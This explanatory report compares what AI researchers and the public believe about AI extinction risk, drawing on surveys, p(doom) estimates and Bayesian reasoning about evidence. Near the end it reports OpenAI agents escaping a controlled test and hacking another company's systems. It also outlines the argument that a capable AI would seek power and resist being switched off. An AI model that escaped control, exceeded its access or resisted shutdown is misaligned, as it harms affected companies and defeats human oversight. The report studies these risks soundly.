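# Agreement about AI risk between people who work in AI and people who do not, and what it is evidence of

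## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Some people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems believe that AI could cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who have never worked on AI believe this too. Writers on the subject call either outcome an existential catastrophe, and the probability a person assigns to AI causing one is informally called their p(doom). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes how the idea reached a mass audience after AI company staff issued public warnings in September 2026.

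Suppose an AI researcher says AI might destroy humanity, and a nurse with no technical training says so too. Does someone who is undecided now have two pieces of evidence, or one? The nurse may have noticed something about how institutions handle dangerous tools that the researcher missed, or may have read an interview with the researcher and mostly be repeating the researcher's opinion. Counting the people who agree doesn't show which of these happened. It also matters whether the two mean the same thing, and whether either would have said it even if it were false.

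### Insiders, outsiders and experts

In this report, an insider is anyone whose work is AI research or development. Insiders include the staff of frontier companies (the few firms, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable models), academic researchers, and safety specialists, who study how AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it. These groups overlap, since frontier companies also employ safety specialists.

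People who work in AI disagree with each other about its risks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI professionals and graduate students how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Field surveyed at most ten safety researchers and recruited most of them through a single fellowship, so their exact average means little. But a gap this large is hard to attribute to chance, and the claim that AI researchers are worried is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which researchers.

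Outsiders, the people who do not work in AI, are at least as mixed a group as those who do. They include the general public, scholars in other fields such as economics or philosophy, and forecasters. Some of the forecasters are superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions about short-term world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* summarises a survey from May and June 2026 in which respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The public gave this a 35% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median AI expert 62%. The AI experts fell between the two groups of outsiders, whose estimates were so far apart that an average would have represented neither group.

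"Expert" causes the most trouble here, because each survey team defines it differently. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, a standard that a computer-vision researcher can meet without ever having thought about catastrophe. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), surveyed more than 4,000 people who had written online preprints, and so included scientists who only apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 people, defines experts by their knowledge of AI's harms. It includes policy advisers and governance specialists, so a think-tank analyst who has never trained a model can qualify.

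None of these definitions requires tested skill at predicting what AI will do to society. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and their results support that description. When they asked in what year machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same question about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations are roughly bundles of tasks, so a gap of about 70 years suggests that the wording strongly affected the answers. Only about one respondent in ten said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI.

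In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that no job or credential makes anyone an expert on when AI powerful enough to transform society will arrive. The question draws on neuroscience, growth economics, history and probability as well as computer science. He thinks relying on AI researchers alone would be like relying on solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, because each group has only part of the picture. His point applies more strongly to forecasts of catastrophe, which also require guessing how governments, companies and armies will behave.

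One partial test is a 2022 forecasting tournament among 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear, biological and climate risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 short-run questions, out of 172, whose outcomes were known by then. Superforecasters and specialists had nearly identical accuracy overall, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The specialists did less badly on AI progress. Across four benchmarks, they had given an average probability of 24.6% to what then happened, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. But accuracy on the short-run questions did not correlate with forecasters' estimates of the long-run risks. So knowing about AI seems to help at least a little with predicting its progress, but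 nobody has yet shown that it helps with predicting whether AI will be disastrous for humanity.

People disagree about how much this should count against insiders. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for probabilities of doom, because it treats them as having privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain they are. They cite a prediction from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology will be less sure about it than people one step removed. Grace and colleagues reply, in effect, that researchers' familiarity with the technology still puts them among the people best placed to make an educated guess, and that an average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a researcher can know a great deal that bears on the question without knowing enough to justify a figure to the nearest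 ten percentage points.

### Three claims in one sentence

"AI might destroy humanity" can express at least three claims. The first is about probability, that an existential catastrophe has a particular chance of happening. The second is about priority, that the danger deserves more money, research or attention than it gets. The third is about policy, that companies should slow down or that governments should make them. People switch between these claims within a paragraph, and agreement on one can look like agreement on all of them.

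Even by itself, the probability claim can mean different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known researchers that range from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that many of these people give no time limit and that "doom" may mean extinction or only permanent disempowerment. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. These two estimates could be consistent, since a constant 10% risk per decade compounds to 50% after about 66 years.

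Differing conditions make estimates as hard to compare as differing dates do. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts p(doom) at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepted that figure, but thought a slowdown had a 50% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, would have an overall p(doom) of 40%. Some figures are barely estimates. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying alongside that figure, "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

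How probable a risk is and how much priority it deserves are separate questions. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent, because someone can think that the alarm is exaggerated and that the remaining danger is still worth a researcher's time.

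The same distinction removes an apparent contradiction between two of the largest surveys of AI researchers. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan's team sees this figure as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. It does correct the idea that extinction is researchers' main worry, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. A researcher can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

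People who work in AI are divided on policy, though more over the pace of AI progress than over safety research. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 70% wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower than the current speed, 39% chose faster, and 27% chose the current speed.

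Members of the public also treat how dangerous AI is and what to do about it as separate questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll of 2,051 US adults in which most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. They wanted its development to be slower, though most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll taken a few days earlier, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity and 48% favoured a pause. If the same people answered both questions, at least 15% of the sample saw that risk and did not back a pause. The researcher and the nurse could therefore both say that AI might destroy humanity and still vote for opposing policies.

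### Evidence as a ratio

How far should one warning move an undecided person? It helps to start with a claim that will turn out either true or false, such as that AI will cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. A warning is evidence for the claim to the extent that people are more likely to give it if the claim is true than if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false.

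Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how a belief should change with evidence, takes its simplest form in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

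P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. The formula comes from dividing P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) by the matching expression for P(not-H | E), so that P(E) cancels.

If a source says "dangerous" with probability 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.2 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. A listener who first gave the claim a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to odds of 3 to 9, which is a probability of 3 in 12, or 25%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 such situations, the claim is true in 100, and the source warns in 60 of them. The source also warns in 180 of the 900 situations where the claim is false. So 60 of the 240 warnings, or 25%, are right.

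The result depends on the listener's starting probability. The same warning raises one person's estimate from 50% to 75% but another's from 1% to only about 3%, so two reasonable people can hear the same speaker, respond correctly, and remain far apart. Silence is also evidence, because if this source had said nothing alarming, the ratio would have been 0.4 / 0.8, or one half, and the listener at 10% should have dropped to about 5%.

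A high rate of warning is not evidence of danger by itself. Someone who says "dangerous" with probability 0.9 whether or not the claim is true has a ratio of 1, and their warning gives listeners no reason to change their minds. This is why the lack of a tested forecasting skill matters so much. For a weather forecaster, anyone can look up how often a storm warning came before a storm and how often before a calm day, and so estimate both halves of the ratio. For AI there is only one case, and its outcome is not yet known. If about half of AI researchers give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, that share measures how often researchers say so in the world as it is, whether dangerous or safe, but not how often they would say so if the opposite were true. The 0.6 and the 0.2 therefore have to come from judgement about how people form such beliefs, and much of the disagreement over how much weight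 insiders' warnings deserve is about the 0.2.

### Independence, given the truth

We need one more idea before returning to the researcher and the nurse. Ann and Ben each say that a storm is coming. In one version, they have both looked at the same barometer in the hall. In the other, each has looked at a barometer at home, and the two barometers go wrong at different times. Each barometer in this example points to "storm" before 80% of storms.

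Now suppose we already know that a storm is coming. Ben has an 80% chance of predicting it, whether he and Ann have separate barometers or share one. Then we learn that Ann predicted it. If they have separate barometers, Ben's chance is still 80%. If they share one, we can infer the reading from Ann's prediction, and Ben is certain to agree with her, assuming both read the dial correctly. The same holds for false alarms on calm days. Two opinions are independent, given the truth, when learning one doesn't further help us predict the other. Ann's and Ben's predictions are independent in this sense only if they have separate barometers.

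The phrase "given the truth" is necessary because Ann and Ben will usually agree even with two barometers, since the same weather acts on both instruments. That kind of agreement is what makes a pair of observers useful. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, put the condition in causal terms by requiring the state of the world to be the latest common cause of everyone's vote, meaning the last thing in the causal chain to influence all of them. The weather meets this condition when Ann and Ben read separate barometers, but when they share one, the latest common cause is its needle. Dietrich and List argue that a shared body of evidence plays the same role as the needle in arguably every courtroom and in many panels of experts.

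Whether two opinions are independent depends on what we hold fixed. If we fix the position of the shared needle, instead of the weather, then any mistakes Ann and Ben make in reading it may well be independent. *Independent opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) distinguishes four notions of independence for this sort of reason, and argues that the right one depends on circumstances such as what evidence everybody can see. Someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous should hold fixed the truth about AI, since that is what the opinions are supposed to be evidence of.

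Independence also has little to do with whether people have met. Ann and Ben could be strangers who pass through the hall an hour apart, and their predictions would still depend on the same barometer. Separate barometers don't guarantee independence either. If one factory fitted both with the same bad spring, Ann and Ben will miss the same storms.

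## Where the two groups agree and where they do not

How much AI insiders and outsiders agree depends on the claim. A fair comparison requires asking both groups the same question at about the same time. Surveys about everyday harms and regulation come close to this. On extinction, separate teams have usually surveyed the two groups, asking AI researchers for a probability and the public how worried they are.

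### Benefits and everyday harms

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes closest to a fair comparison. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults from a nationally representative panel between 12 and 18 August 2024, and 1,013 US-based AI experts between 14 August and 31 October. It recruited the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Some of the conferences covered business, policy or social science, so the experts probably include people who study AI without building it.

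The experts were much more optimistic about AI than the public. Among the experts, 56% expected it to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Just over half of the public (51%) were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. The gap was wider when Pew asked about respondents' own lives. Among the experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and 43% of the public expected it to harm them.

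O'Donovan and colleagues, of University College London, found a similar gap. They surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in many countries between 20 June and 22 July 2024, and compared the results with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the UK public. 87% of researchers and 57% of the public thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater. The other 4% of researchers and 15% of the public gave neither answer. Leaving them out changes the 87% and 57% to 91% and 67%, which narrows the gap from 30 percentage points to 24, still a large difference. The surveys were also about a year apart, and only the public survey was limited to the UK, though O'Donovan's team found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest.

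The groups were much closer on what could go wrong. When researchers and the public chose from a list of negative impacts, both put disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime in the top three. Their choices then diverged, with the public putting worse customer service fourth and researchers putting less social interaction fourth. Pew also found similar levels of concern about some harms. 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions.

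Two groups can rank harms in the same order and still differ in how much they worry about them. Researchers ranked less social interaction higher on their list than the public did, yet in Pew's surveys the public worried more than experts about losing human connection (57% to 37%). The public was also more likely to be highly concerned about job losses (56% to 25%). But experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer jobs for them, compared with 33% of the public.

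The two groups agree about the dangers of AI but disagree widely about how those dangers compare with the benefits. Part of the reason may be that many AI scientists see both large risks and large benefits, so they can share the public's fears and still favour AI overall. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and colleagues that put 41% of AI scientists in this category, compared with 21% of the public.

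### Regulation, control and consent

Although the experts were much more optimistic about AI than the public, Pew found that the two groups had similar views on control and regulation. Majorities of both wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives (57% of experts and 55% of the public), and majorities of both worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would go too far (56% of experts and about six in ten of the public). Most people in both groups also had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly (55% of experts and 59% of the public).

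Experts' answers to that last question differed by where they work. At universities, 60% lacked confidence in companies, almost the same as the public's figure, but at private companies only 39% did. The agreement is therefore mostly between the public and academics. Wanting more regulation is also a broad position. Someone who fears deepfakes and someone who fears extinction could both tell Pew that the government won't go far enough, yet want different laws.

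*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, meaning academics and industry professionals who work on AI. Most respondents in both groups said companies should not be allowed to train AI systems on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. The majority was much larger among the public, at 90% compared with 64% of practitioners. In favour were 4% of the public and 31% of practitioners.

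The two groups reached the same verdict but held it with different strength, at least in this sample. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people exchange survey responses, and asked participants to pass the survey on, so nobody can say how well the sample represents either group. The 26-point difference is probably too big to come from chance alone, but it could come from the recruitment.

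O'Donovan's team asked about the same issue and found no such difference. In their survey, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of those in industry said companies should train only on material whose creators had given explicit permission. In a separate survey from 2023, 37% of the UK public said the same. Excluding people who answered "don't know", who made up a quarter of the public but only 5% of researchers, the shares are about 49% for both the public and academics and 45% for industry.

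The surveys probably conflict partly because they offered different answers. O'Donovan's respondents could also choose a system in which creators opt out, and someone who opposes training without consent might accept that. Researchers answered similarly in both surveys. About a quarter of those in O'Donovan's thought companies should be free to train on anything publicly available, compared with 31% in Loakman and Lin's. The public's answers differed much more between the two surveys. Most people in both groups want some limit on training, but it isn't clear that the public wants it more strongly.

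### Researchers and the probability of extinction

The main evidence on insiders' views of existential catastrophe comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times since 2016. In the third survey, in October 2023, Grace and colleagues tested how much the wording mattered by randomly giving each respondent one of three questions. The first and broadest asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked for the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The third added a 100-year limit to the first. The full texts are in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

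On the broadest question, the median answer was 5% and 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. On the question about losing control, the median was 10% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance. The second pair of figures should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each question, so no individual was inconsistent. But random assignment should have made the groups alike, so the difference comes from either the wording or chance.

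Chance could reasonably explain the difference, even though one median is double the other. With groups of 1,321 and 661 people, a difference between 47% and 51% isn't unusual. The median can jump when people answer in round numbers. If few respondents write 6%, 7%, 8% or 9%, the median stays at 5% until half of all respondents answer 10% or more, and then it doubles.

The 100-year limit had a clearer effect. It lowered the estimates, as we would expect, because it excludes later catastrophes. With the limit, 41% gave at least a 10% chance. A fourth format made the most difference. All respondents were asked to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave extremely bad outcomes, with human extinction as the example, an average of 9%, compared with 16.2% on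 the broadest question. If anything, assuming that such machines exist should have raised the estimate. Having to leave room for four other outcomes seems to have lowered it.

An experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), discussed by AI Impacts, suggests that larger effects may be possible. It reminded people of some rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that this means "5%" is only a way of saying "very unlikely". Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to read as clumsy attempts at a tiny number. AI Impacts also knows of only one study that has found the effect. These are good reasons to think that many researchers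 don't regard the risk as negligible, but they don't show that a researcher who writes 5% could tell it apart from 2% or 15%.

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the analysis covered 1,580 respondents. On the broadest question, the median had risen to 10%, while the average had risen less sharply, to 18.3%. Across all three extinction questions, 51% gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts thinks the sample has too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample.

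The same researchers were more concerned about other things. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, 83% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with badly set goals or AI causing a catastrophe. Disinformation was also among the public's top three concerns in O'Donovan's comparison, so researchers who give extinction a substantial probability have much the same view as the public of what deserves most concern.

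O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability hides how unsure a researcher is. For example, one researcher might study the arguments for months and settle on 10%, while another has no idea and writes 10% because it sounds cautious. The survey records the same answer for both. O'Donovan's team instead let people describe their main worry in their own words. The 3% who named existential risk were, more exactly, 3.4% of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer.

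Asking in this way has its own wording problem, which arises when the researchers sort the answers. O'Donovan's team put worries about alignment and control (keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human control) in a separate category, at 4.0%, and worries about human disempowerment in another, at 1.0%. AI Impacts asks about loss of control and severe disempowerment in the same question as extinction. Adding the three categories gives at most 8.4%, because one answer could fall into more than one category. That is more than double the headline figure, but less than the 10.6% who named malicious use. O'Donovan's team is right that most researchers have something else at the top of their list, but "3%" understates how many put these worries there.

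AI Impacts makes two replies to people who think researchers shouldn't guess about the future. The first is that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about an existential catastrophe, and even rough guesses are enough to refute that. The second is that policy depends on such guesses anyway, because a government deciding whether to hurry or restrain a technology has to guess the size of the harms and benefits, whether or not it writes down a number. AI Impacts also concedes that experts' predictions are often inconsistent when a question is worded differently, and that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment or other terrible outcomes.

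Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint from some critics, that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts society from discrimination, lost privacy and other harms that AI already causes. This argument is about priorities, and it would stand even if the probabilities were accurate. The argument about uncertainty, however, does affect how to read the numbers. The surveys seem to support the conclusion that about half of the researchers who responded take the risk seriously enough to give it a probability of 10% or more, but not that the chance of catastrophe is 10% or that researchers as a group have measured it.

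### "Concerned", "moderate risk" and 5%

Members of the public have mostly described the risk in words rather than numbers. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online between 13 and 15 September 2026 for a Politico poll reported by The Blaze. It found that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this, and 26% saw a moderate risk, making up the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk.

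A survey of researchers soon afterwards produced almost the same total. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, says that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Cybernews asked how plausible it was that an AI system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of the respondents, 30.4% answered "very plausible" and 33.3% answered "somewhat plausible", a total of 63.7%.

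The similar figures, 63% of the public and 64% of researchers, don't show that the two groups agree, because they answered different questions. The researchers judged whether a self-improving system would pose a major risk within five years, while the public judged how likely AI is to destroy humanity by any means. Someone can find it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk and still think the chance that it destroys humanity is 2%. The researchers' figure also comes from a sample of 103, so it could be off by about nine points in either direction through chance alone.

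Verbal answers would be hard to compare even with identical questions. Suppose each person has some probability p that AI destroys humanity, and says "at least a moderate risk" whenever p reaches a personal threshold t. Then, in any group,

share who say "at least a moderate risk" = share for whom p ≥ t

A poll measures the left-hand side, which depends on both what people believe and how they use the word. If everyone in both groups believed the probability was exactly 5%, but 63% of the public and only 30% of researchers had thresholds of 5% or lower, the poll would show a 33-point gap between people with identical beliefs. Two groups with very different beliefs can also produce matching totals.

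There is no standard threshold for calling a risk high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article on interviews with current and former AI company staff, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and considers that number absurdly high. Another person might call 10% moderate, or even low.

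"Concerned" is even harder to turn into a number, because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a respondent might choose "extreme concern" for one of their scenarios because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. People can also be concerned about different outcomes. Most respondents to the CBS News poll worried about AI models harming people, which could mean anything from a car crash to human extinction.

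"Catastrophe" has the same problem even when experts attach a probability to it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged in late 2025 that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if business went on as usual. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. This makes the finding less alarming than it sounds next to the AI Impacts surveys.

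The closest match in wording is in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which used a question adapted from the broadest one in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60% and their average was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and an average of 16.2% among the AI researchers. The audience's answers are much better evidence of their own views than of the public's, because they had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. The comparison with researchers is also inexact, because the audience answered more than two years later, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and had an extra phrase in their question about AI advancing unimpeded.

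One comparison between the large surveys is still possible, because "almost certainly" has a rough numerical meaning. Take it to mean at least 90%, and let x be the share of researchers in the December 2024 survey who gave an answer that high. We know that 26% gave at least 25%, that another 25% gave between 10% and 25%, and that the average was 18.2%. The average has to be at least as large as it would be if everyone else had given the lowest answer their category allows:

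0.90x + 0.25(0.26 − x) + 0.10(0.25) ≤ 0.182

This gives x ≤ 0.14, so at most 14% of these researchers were nearly certain of catastrophe. The real share is probably well below that, because the others will not all have given the lowest possible answer. Among the public, 17% were nearly certain, even though their question was narrower than the researchers', which also covered severe disempowerment. The two surveys were 21 months apart, and researchers may have become more worried since, but on these figures near-certainty of catastrophe was more common among the public than among people who publish AI research.

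### What to do, and for what reasons

AI researchers were still divided on policy in December 2024. When AI Impacts asked again which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. Most (72%) wanted safety research to have more priority. The public was divided too. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause, 31% wanted AI development to continue and 22% didn't know.

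Researchers may have moved towards the public since then. Playtech says that almost four in ten researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. But the question had also changed, and a researcher could think that frontier companies should slow down and still feel most optimistic about a world in which AI progresses quickly and safely. The survey included only 103 researchers, so it would be unwise to conclude that most of the field now wants a slowdown.

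The two groups may support the same conclusion for different reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They had a specific worry, that AI systems would take over the work of developing better AI systems, though the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this would lead to explosive growth. A member of the public who sees a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity might have the same scenario in mind, or might be influenced by a film or by a general distrust of technology companies.

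Many researchers suspect that the public's reasons are bad. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of their respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely." O'Donovan's team found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much. So a researcher could give catastrophe a 10% chance and still think that someone outside the field who says AI might destroy humanity has reached a reasonable conclusion for bad reasons.

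The table sets the main claims side by side, with the wording and dates that limit each comparison.

| Claim | Insiders | Outsiders | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% of AI researchers, 2024 (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 57% of the UK public, 2023 | Majorities of both do, but researchers far more often |
| AI will be good for the United States over 20 years | 56% of AI experts, 2024 (Pew Research Center) | 17% of US adults, 2024 | No |
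| Inaccurate information from AI is a high concern | 70% of AI experts, 2024 (Pew Research Center) | 66% of US adults, 2024 | Yes |
| AI job losses are a high concern | 25% of AI experts, 2024 (Pew Research Center) | 56% of US adults, 2024 | No |
| Too little regulation is a bigger worry than too much | 56% of AI experts, 2024 (Pew Research Center) | About 60% of US adults, 2024 | Yes, without saying which rules |
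| Companies shouldn't train on copyrighted work without consent | 64% of practitioners, 2025 (Loakman and Lin) | 90% of a convenience sample, 2025 | Yes; the difference in strength is uncertain |
| AI could cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe | 51% gave at least a 10% chance, December 2024 (Portfolio) | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, September 2026 (The Blaze) | Many in both take it seriously; the sizes can't be compared |
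| AI development should slow down or pause | 34% most optimistic about slower progress, December 2024 (Portfolio); more than half for slowing or stopping, 2026 (Sandle) | 48% for a pause, September 2026 (The Blaze) | Unclear; both groups are divided and the questions differ |

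## How the same belief reached both groups

Many people in both groups take the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. The researcher and the nurse might have reached the same belief by any of four routes, each of which would leave different evidence.

- Both saw the same events. Worry should then rise in both groups soon after something happens, including among people who haven't heard anyone else interpret it.
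- One took the other's word, which philosophers call testimony. Worry should then rise in one group after the other speaks out, mostly among people who heard the speakers and trust them, and it should settle near the speakers' own estimate.
- Both met the same argument. People should then be able to give its steps, and hearing it should change their minds even if they have no special reason to trust whoever presents it. People who already knew the argument should hardly move.
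- Each had reasons of their own, unrelated to the other's. Their explanations should then differ, and refuting the researcher's reasons would leave the nurse's belief as it was.

The same belief can reach one person by several of these routes. The nurse might read about an incident, hear a researcher explain why it matters, and accept the explanation partly because it came from a researcher. The evidence can therefore show that a route was important, but rarely that it was the only one.

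### The same events

According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, OpenAI revealed in the summer of 2026 that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems without either company knowing at first.

Both groups heard about this, but few people in either group saw it. OpenAI's staff could examine the agents' records, compare them with records of ordinary tests, and find out about smaller incidents that never reached the news. Everyone else, including AI researchers at universities and rival companies, had to rely on published accounts, though the researchers could interpret them better than a nurse could.

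Access to the ordinary tests matters because the strength of the evidence depends on how often agents escape. One escape in a hundred tests would suggest that agents are hard to control, while one in ten million might be a freak accident. OpenAI's staff may have a rough idea of the rate, but a newspaper reader knows only that at least one escape happened.

Chatbots are more equally visible to both groups. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a nurse could ask it the same questions as a leading researcher, and by October 2025, 58% of the 1,770 US adults polled by Yahoo/YouGov (2025) had used a chatbot. But the two could learn different things from the same answers. The nurse would see a program that wrote fluently and sometimes made things up. The researcher would also know that its developers had got this far largely by making an existing kind of system bigger, and that they could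 probably make further progress the same way.

### The same argument

The argument that AI could end humanity is much older than chatbots. It usually goes like this. People will eventually build machines that are better than humans at most intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so these machines could design better ones, and their lead over us could grow quickly. Nobody knows how to make sure such a machine has the goals we want. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to gain power and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve the goal. If it is much more capable than we are, we could lose control of it permanently.

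Parts of this argument date from the first years of computing. The New Statesman quotes the mathematician Alan Turing as predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design even better machines. From around 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, developed the steps about goals and power. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger audience.

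None of these later writers came from machine learning, the branch of AI that produced today's chatbots. Good and Bostrom were outsiders. Yudkowsky counts as an insider because AI safety was his job, but he was not training the systems he warned about. The people training them took little notice for years. Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, recalls in a 2023 podcast interview, Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, that he first came across the idea about a decade earlier, when it was not a subject in machine learning. He guesses that the share of the field paying attention had since grown from 0.1% to perhaps 5%.

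Some leading developers took up the argument before there was much sign of the technology it describes. AI Impacts' *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI* collects dated quotations. In 2017 Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, mentioned the "Nick Bostrom style of fear" that AI could destroy humanity and said he could see no reason in principle why it couldn't happen. In 2018 Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind, said that many of Bostrom's worries were technical questions that needed a lot more research. These references to Bostrom show that the developers and his readers outside the field were discussing the same argument, with a common source. They don't prove that Bostrom persuaded the developers, who may have used his name as a convenient label for something they already believed.

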